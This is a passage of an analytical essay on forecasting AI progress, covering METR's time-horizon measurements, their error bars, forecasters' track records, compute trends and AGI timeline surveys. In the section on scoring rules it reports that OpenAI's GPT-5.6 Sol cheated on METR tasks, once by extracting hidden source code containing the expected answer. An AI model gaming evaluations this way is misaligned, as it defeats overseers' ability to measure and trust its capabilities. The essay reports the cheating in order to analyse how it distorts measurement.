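Among questions about advanced AI, those about the value of a measured quantity six to eighteen months ahead come closest to statistical uncertainty. Analysts have years of past measurements, companies release new AI systems often, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. The best-known measurement is the time horizon, published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task.

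METR also relies on the trend. In late 2025 it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's programming system GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It described the result as on trend and judged the system a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script), and the longest take a working day or more. Researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR had no usable human time, researchers estimated one.

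Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, and *h* and *β* are the values that best fit the curve to that system's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

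For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, taken from METR's data file. These imply a *β* of about 0.6, a very shallow curve, with the predicted success rate falling only from 50% at 12 hours to about 40% at 24 hours. Small changes in performance therefore change the horizon a lot. If the whole curve shifted so that the system passed 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would rise to about 17 hours.

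METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. A program randomly draws task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic system. It shows roughly how different the result might have been if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind.

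The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A suite with too many tasks that are easy for AI raises every system's horizon, which moves the trend line up on a logarithmic chart without tilting it much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human testers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might still affect the growth rate. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those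 tasks look shorter than they are.

### What the error bars leave out

Every resample uses the same equation, the same rule for scoring attempts and the same start date for the trend. These are structural choices, so resampling the tasks cannot show how much the answer would change if METR had chosen differently.

The choice of start date for the trend matters most for forecasting. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. On this suite, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, or every 89 days from 2024. The 95% interval for the 2023 estimate is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two estimates. Each estimate assumes that growth has been steady since its start date. The table shows what each doubling time implies.

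| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 18 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.1 times | 17 times | 71 times |

Forecasts based on the fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of about 2 after six months, nearly 5 after twelve and 10 after eighteen. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same release ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. The sampling of tasks therefore adds more uncertainty to a six-month forecast than the choice of trend does. The two add about the same amount at twelve months, and the choice of trend adds more after that.

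Past data give only limited help with that choice. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but leaving out the S-curve also means that METR's error bars don't reflect a possible slowdown. Kwa and colleagues noted a similar limitation in their own extrapolation to month-long tasks. Their 80% interval for the date was only about two years wide, but it left out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, the two sources of most of their uncertainty.

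Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the success curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. Restricting the suite to private tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks.

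METR points out that other reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the published intervals. This is reassuring, though it is partly because the intervals are wide. Most of these alternatives also lower recent 50% horizons, so a planner who treats the published estimate as the centre of the distribution is probably starting a little too high.

The scoring rule can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system cheated more often than any public system METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks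 then have no data. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the system could have done the task honestly, and resampling the results can't fill that gap.

### When the long tasks run out

METR needs tasks that a system often fails in order to estimate the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. People completed five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even this enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

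Near the top of the task suite, a model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few surprising failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. Better results should not lower the score, but they did here because there were too few long tasks to constrain the curve.

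When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is therefore the spread around an estimate that METR considers unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they may change what is being measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the chart. They see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the old relationship. Difficulty might flatten out again, in which case horizons would rise sharply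 without much change in ability, or it might climb steeply. This is an example of the extrapolation problem that Norton and colleagues raised in their exchange over the 2003 scheme.

METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Progress on some capabilities still looks exponential, but systems remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

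The new version can again measure the most capable models, but the old growth rates may not carry over to it. Time Horizon 1.1 was a much smaller change, and it still shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Forecasters will probably need results from several more model releases on the new tasks before they can trust a growth rate. Other tests also run into their limits. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a benchmark can saturate before the end of an eighteen-month forecast that relies on it.

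### How near-term forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI benchmark scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from forecasters with strong track records, found this in its 2022 tournament and again more recently. Its experts' median forecast for the score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%.

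Forecasts based on trend lines have also been too low. METR's 2025 trend had a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, it predicts a horizon of about 5 hours by February 2026. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the prediction is at the very bottom of the interval for that estimate. The trend line itself would have given an even lower prediction, because o3 was already above it.

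Forecasts were further off for systems that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon for such answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end exceeds the 7 minutes predicted for 2028. The range is wide because Astra nearly saturated their tasks.

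There are also signs that AI capabilities have begun to improve faster. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its finding that, on an index of benchmarks, Anthropic's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that someone looking only at public systems could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased systems are included,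 and outside forecasters normally don't have access to those.

Forecasts of real work have erred in the other direction. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real internal research tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. METR never claimed that its horizon measured everyday work, so this doesn't show that the chart is wrong about its own tasks. But a planner who reads the chart as a forecast of useful work will probably expect too much too soon.

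### Can forecasters who are always too slow be corrected?

Weather services use thousands of past forecasts to correct consistent errors in their models. AI forecasters have far fewer resolved forecasts to work with, a shortage that Sarma and colleagues list as one of the field's main weaknesses. The resolved forecasts that exist are also not independent. If AI progress speeds up in one year, it will beat the forecasts on ten benchmarks at once, and those ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

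The size of the correction is also unclear. Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's experts now predict 50% on a similar benchmark. Their earlier forecast of 14% was 19 percentage points too low, which suggests correcting the new one to 69%. It was also too low by a factor of 2.4, but multiplying the new forecast by 2.4 gives an impossible 120%. Measured in odds, the usual way of handling percentages that cannot exceed 100, the error was a factor of 3, which gives 75%. One miss is not enough to tell which correction is right. The experts may also have already raised their new forecast in response to the miss, in which case any further correction would adjust for the same error twice.

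A modest upward correction still seems justified when the same panel forecasts the same type of question about scores that a program can check. Forecasters also have enough evidence to assign more probability to fast outcomes, but not enough to say exactly how large either adjustment should be. Naam's comparison is a reason not to apply the same correction to forecasts of real work.

### Training compute

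Over a year or so, the computation used to train AI systems is easier to forecast than what the systems can do. Computation can be measured by counting calculations, without deciding how hard a task is or whether cheating counts. Companies must also order chips and build data centres well in advance, so much of next year's capacity already exists or is under construction. Sarma and colleagues attribute the regularity of compute trends to the economics of hardware. However, outsiders have to estimate the figures for many systems because companies often keep them private.

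Long extrapolations of compute also go wrong. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would have meant more than a millionfold increase, which no company could have paid for. The trend clearly had to slow, but past data did not show when. A company or government can also stop a training run, and past growth rates don't help predict that decision.

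A forecast of compute does not translate directly into a forecast of time horizon either. In METR's study of Anthropic, the acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute, so even a perfect forecast of compute would have missed it.

### Where a distribution can be used as it stands

Training compute six to twelve months ahead qualifies, provided the planner keeps a separate probability for a deliberate halt. Scores on an unchanged test also qualify up to about six months ahead, as long as the systems are well inside the test's range. The 50% horizons of the strongest systems no longer meet that condition on Time Horizon 1.1. Their 80% horizons remain usable because they fall among tasks of an hour or two, where METR has many more tasks, although a planner should allow for another factor of two because of the choice of curve. A published interval for a system that METR has already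 tested can also be used to compare it with other systems on the same suite.

At twelve months, a planner can still calculate with probabilities, but must judge how much weight to give each doubling time in the table, and careful analysts may choose different weights. If the decision is the same for doubling times of 89 and 196 days, the weights don't matter and the planner can go ahead.

By eighteen months, the trends' projections differ by a factor of ten, and the test may have saturated or METR may have replaced it. It is then better to treat the three doubling times as scenarios and to add a slowdown and a further acceleration. Extending the same trends for years to predict when AGI will arrive widens the gap further. Forecasts of work that no program can score, such as choosing a research direction, should use scenarios even at six months, because METR has only just begun to measure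 such work and there is no trend to extend yet.

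## When AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by most of a century, even among those published in 2026. They differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently and partly because they disagree about how AI develops.

### Forecasts as of late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median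 superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 estimate therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that it does, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so on these figures the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of separate questions as one person's answers.

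AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, researchers see a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The analysis covers 1,580 of the 19,874 researchers invited. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws on. This may make the estimated date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company staff.

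Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, although the site's criteria are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. His group also forecasts an earlier milestone, an AI programmer so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier.

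In the newest poll, a small one, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-educated person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible.

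| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll (Playtech) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-educated person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | AGI, which his group defines by comparison with the best human professionals | About 2030 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | A system meets the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
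| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

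### What the definition and the wording do

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes as the largest of its kind. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

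Different respondents answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations. Delayed adoption would not explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps "tasks" made respondents think of things software does, while "occupations" made them think of surgeons and plumbers. The gap was still 56 years in the next survey, and Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why it is so large.

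Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the year by which the chance of a milestone would reach a given level, and others gave the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing can move the forecast date for a single milestone by ten to fifteen years.

Each respondent supplies only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If analysts give the task and occupation answers from 2023 equal weight, the median expert sees a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' probabilities for 2048 ranges from 1%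 to 60%.

The Institute's panel has a different complication, since its members predict what the panel will agree on. An earlier survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. These predicted shares are not probabilities, because someone who thinks a scenario has a 60% chance might still expect 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens. The Institute revised its report after a critic pointed this out, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question is better because it asks for the probability of a majority.

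Kokotajlo's date is about twenty years earlier than the Institute's, even though his group compares AI with the best professionals and the Institute compares it only with those at the 90th percentile. The gap must therefore come mostly from different views of how AI progresses rather than different definitions.

### Rival models, and whether present methods suffice

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, is the best-known attempt to calculate when AGI will arrive. It estimates how much computation the human brain performs, uses that to estimate how much is needed to train a comparable AI system, and projects when somebody will be able to afford it. Her median was about 2050. Since then, computation has grown and algorithms have improved faster than she assumed, and analysts who put the newer trends into the model get about 2030.

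Trend extrapolation starts from measured performance, such as METR's time horizons. This avoids the uncertain comparison between AI and the brain, but it depends on how well test performance reflects general ability, which is also uncertain. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* each describe one detailed path from current systems to AGI. The detail makes the assumed order of events easy to criticise, but it doesn't show how likely that path is compared with others.

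All of these methods depend on whether more computation and data, with gradual improvements to current designs, are enough to produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in the field. People who think current approaches are enough point out that performance has improved predictably with computation over several orders of magnitude, and that no one has given a principled reason why it should stop. They also take the breadth of what large systems can do as a sign that the systems are learning something general.

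Sceptics disagree about how much is missing. Some expect improved designs, perhaps with better integration of symbolic reasoning, to close the gap in the 2030s or 2040s. Others, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that systems built to predict the next word lack a model of the world and an ability to plan. LeCun still said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Good training text is also limited. One estimate is that AI developers will use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether machine-written text can replace it.

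The most pessimistic argument is that today's systems can't reach AGI and can't invent the designs that would. The second claim is important because if current systems fall short but can do the research that finds a better method, the shortfall may delay AGI only a little.

Test results have not settled the dispute. By February 2026, an AI system had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation, but Sarma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected better reasoning or better adaptation to the puzzles. They think the most informative evidence will be whether systems that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In the Cybernews poll, about 52% of researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% think current methods are enough and 26% think they might be. Since 66% said that AGI exists or will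 come within five years, at least 18% of the sample must expect a fundamental breakthrough by then or believe that it has already happened.

### How the dates have moved

In the AI Impacts surveys, the estimated date for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 (some accounts give 2060), 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for every occupation rose from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, according to the prediction-market page *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. Kokotajlo also recently moved his date later.

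Some of the change between 2022 and 2023 may come from a different sample, since AI Impacts expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six. The Metaculus median also moved, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Probability theory limits how much movement a forecaster should expect. For an uncertain arrival year,

Var(year) = E[Var(year | evidence)] + Var(E[year | evidence])

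The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain once new evidence is in, and the second is the variance of the shifts that the evidence causes in the average forecast. The typical shift therefore can't be larger than the original standard deviation, and it reaches that size only if the evidence removes all the uncertainty. The quartiles from the Institute's experts, 2039 and 2065, imply a standard deviation of about 19 years if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. If Metaculus users in 2020 were about that uncertain, their median has moved by nearly twice the limit, even though the arrival date is still uncertain.

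The comparison is loose, because nobody has to be typical and the 2020 distribution was probably wider, with a long tail. But a move of that size suggests the forecasters either stated too little uncertainty or reacted too slowly to evidence they could have foreseen. A planner should therefore allow for a wider range than forecasters publish.

The drift in survey dates is not a reliable guide to the next survey, because forecasters who expected to revise their date in a known direction should already have done so. The date for every task moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, and at that rate a survey taken now would give about 2034. But forecasts can reverse direction, as when Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier for years and then moved them later.

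Near-term surprises are also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. The Institute's experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes. This doesn't necessarily mean that people who expect AGI early understand AI better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted events in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could be chance.

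### The case for using probabilities

A planner can learn more from a probability distribution over arrival dates than from a story about the future. The Institute's panel has committed to a definition of AGI, a rule for deciding when it has arrived, and a probability for each of several dates. Anyone can compare these probabilities with next year's to see how far the panel's views have moved. Planners can also use them directly in decisions such as the charitable foundation's choice between quick and slow work, where the best plan changed when the probability of early arrival crossed 0.25 and again when it crossed 0.46.

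A model may be useful even if it can't give a reliable date. Holden Karnofsky defended biological anchors in 2021 as a way of bounding AI timelines, not pinpointing them. A simple calculation shows how this could work. The computation used to train leading systems has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold annual growth, a model that underestimates the computation needed for AGI by a factor of ten gives a date about 1.4 years too early, and an underestimate by a factor of 100,000 makes the date about 7 years too early. Companies can't increase their spending at this rate for long, though. If computation later doubles only every two and a half years, as chips get cheaper, the same errors would make the date about 8 and 42 years too early.

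This implies that the chance of AGI is highest in the years when spending is rising fast, with the remainder spread thinly over the decades after that. A planner can use the shape of this distribution without trusting its median, for instance by preparing most heavily for the next several years while keeping some long-term work going. Cotra's distribution placed substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s, so the newer estimate of about 2030 falls near the early edge of the range she considered likely.

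The bound could fail in either direction. An unexpected improvement in algorithms could bring AGI earlier than any comparison with the brain suggests. If something other than computation is lacking, the model sets no limit on how late AGI could come.

### The case against

No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet proved correct, so no forecaster has a track record of success, and the older predictions that failed are not encouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions about AI timelines and found those of experts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They also found that predictions tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made, though Sarma and colleagues note that the dataset was limited.

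Several current expert medians fit that pattern. The 2024 survey's date for every task was 18 years away, and the dates from the Institute's superforecasters and experts were 21 and 24 years away. A sceptic could say that experts are giving their usual answer. But the same survey's date was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so its respondents have not simply been repeating a fixed distance. The Metaculus and Kokotajlo forecasts are also now well below the range.

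Each AGI timeline model is usually the work of a single person or team, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and small changes to the assumptions about biological efficiency can move the forecast date by decades. Putting a wide distribution over these numbers represents parameter uncertainty but still relies on the assumption that matching the brain's computation yields AGI. Uncertainty about that assumption is model-structure uncertainty, which matters more here.

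Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that his law about chips became more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it did not match the predicted pace. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract money and talent that bring it closer, or lead governments to impose rules that delay it. Sarma and colleagues add that AI forecasters and the companies they study share social networks, so they may all make the same mistake.

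Despite these problems, the forecasts are good evidence that AGI within ten years is a serious possibility. They are much weaker evidence for any specific probability, such as 20% or 60%, which limits how planners can use them.

### RAND's alternative: forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still want governments to build scenarios from AGI forecasts. They think the scenarios should be plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, and they prefer ones that institutions are unprepared for. They warn planners against settling on whichever future seems comfortable.

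The RAND report also rates how robust each kind of signal is:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computation | High | AGI needs computation, but computation may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can overinvest or underinvest |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and the groups of forecasters are biased |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | Assumes that current methods and tests stay relevant |
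| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and highly sensitive to assumptions |
| Economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI. Even by that standard, the high rating for the shift in forecasts seems generous. Surveys, markets and models are different methods, but the people behind them follow the same news about the same AI systems. Investment is not fully independent either, since the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

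Sarma and colleagues then divide policies by how much they depend on the date. Some are sound on any timeline, such as building technical expertise in government, testing AI systems, tracking capability trends and keeping international forums open. These would also remain useful if AI methods changed, because they strengthen institutions and do not rely on one type of AI. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules if AGI is close, or waiting to see how workers are affected if it is not. Officials should say openly which timeline they are assuming and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

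This division is useful, but "sound on any timeline" is an overstatement. An inspectorate that takes four years to build does little good if AGI arrives in two, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposals have this limit. On the shortest timelines, how quickly a measure can take effect matters as much as its durability. Sarma and colleagues also assume that AI investment and progress continue, perhaps at varying rates, and do not develop a scenario of prolonged stagnation. A planner who wants to cover the full range of possibilities would have to add one.

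*Levels of Uncertainty and Strategic Questions About Advanced AI* fairly presents both sides of the common argument that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Money spent on testing and expertise keeps some of its value if AGI is slow to come. But early rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may prevent useful research that nobody can count because it never happened. Taken far enough, the argument would justify almost any spending. For security, though, the paper advises planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

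They ask for concrete warning signs that would prompt officials to reassess their plans, but caution against treating these as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. Leaving the decision to officials also makes it easier for them to do nothing.

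Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the report's prose. Their drafts cited papers that did not exist and sometimes confused distinct concepts, so the researchers had to correct them. At least one confusion seems to remain. The report describes the survey term "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines outperforming people at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. The second standard is much lower, and the report uses it when describing the 69-year gap, which makes the gap look less strange than it is. The argument for scenarios does not depend on this, but the report's definitions are worth checking against the original surveys.

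### Planning for an unknown date at Google DeepMind

An AI company also faces this question when deciding which safety research to fund. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach. They consider AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find 2030 plausible.

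From this they conclude that their safety work should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put it into practice quickly if needed. They considered approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but could not tell whether these would be ready in time. They therefore focused on measures that fit easily into how companies already train AI systems, including AI assistance for human supervisors, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access. These measures are less polished but would be available sooner.

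The reasoning requires only that 2030 be plausible. Shah and colleagues would reach the same conclusion at a probability of 10% or 50%, so this is a good example of planning without an agreed probability distribution over arrival dates. The plan has a drawback if AGI is far away. Slow theoretical work may need to start decades ahead, and it may not get done if every company prefers what is ready soonest. The plan also relies on Shah and colleagues' view that there is no fundamental barrier to superhuman ability under current methods, broadly interpreted. If AGI turns out to need a very different method, measures designed for today's training process may not carry over.

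### Two years, ten years, ever

Whether AGI will arrive within two years, by late 2028, depends heavily on how it is defined. AGI may already be here under a loose definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted at this when the company released its Astra system, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Most forecasters think AGI in a stricter sense is less likely than not to arrive by 2028. The Institute's experts give it only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and even Kokotajlo's middle estimate is later than 2028. Some company leaders disagree. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years.

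A planner can rank the possible outcomes two years from now and perhaps give ranges of probabilities for them, but not precise probabilities. Surprises are still possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about the extent and timing of progress by 2028–2030, and that some abilities have appeared suddenly while overall performance improved steadily. For most decisions over this period, it's better to ask about a specific ability, such as running a software project for several weeks, than about AGI.

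The ten-year question has the deepest uncertainty. Forecasts from the Institute's experts imply a probability below 20% that AGI will arrive by 2036, while those from Metaculus and Kokotajlo imply more than 50%. If the foundation counted arrival by 2036 as "soon" and kept the middle period at 0.3, the first figure would favour slow institution-building and the second would favour quick work. Part of this gap arises because Metaculus uses an easier definition, but that does not explain Kokotajlo's forecast. Comparing the evidence further may not close the gap, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. For this question, it is better to treat early, middle and late arrival as separate scenarios, and to use probabilities only to find where a plan would change.

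People agree more about whether AGI will ever arrive than about when. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the Institute's panel both put the chance before 2100 at 80%, and few respondents to the Cybernews poll thought AGI impossible. The evidence behind this agreement is thin, since nobody has a tested model of how technology develops over a lifetime, and the 2023 survey's forecasts assumed that science would continue undisrupted. But few decisions need a precise probability. A government deciding whether to train any officials in AI would probably make the same choice if the chance of AGI were 60% or 95%.

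## How fast progress would run once AI does AI research

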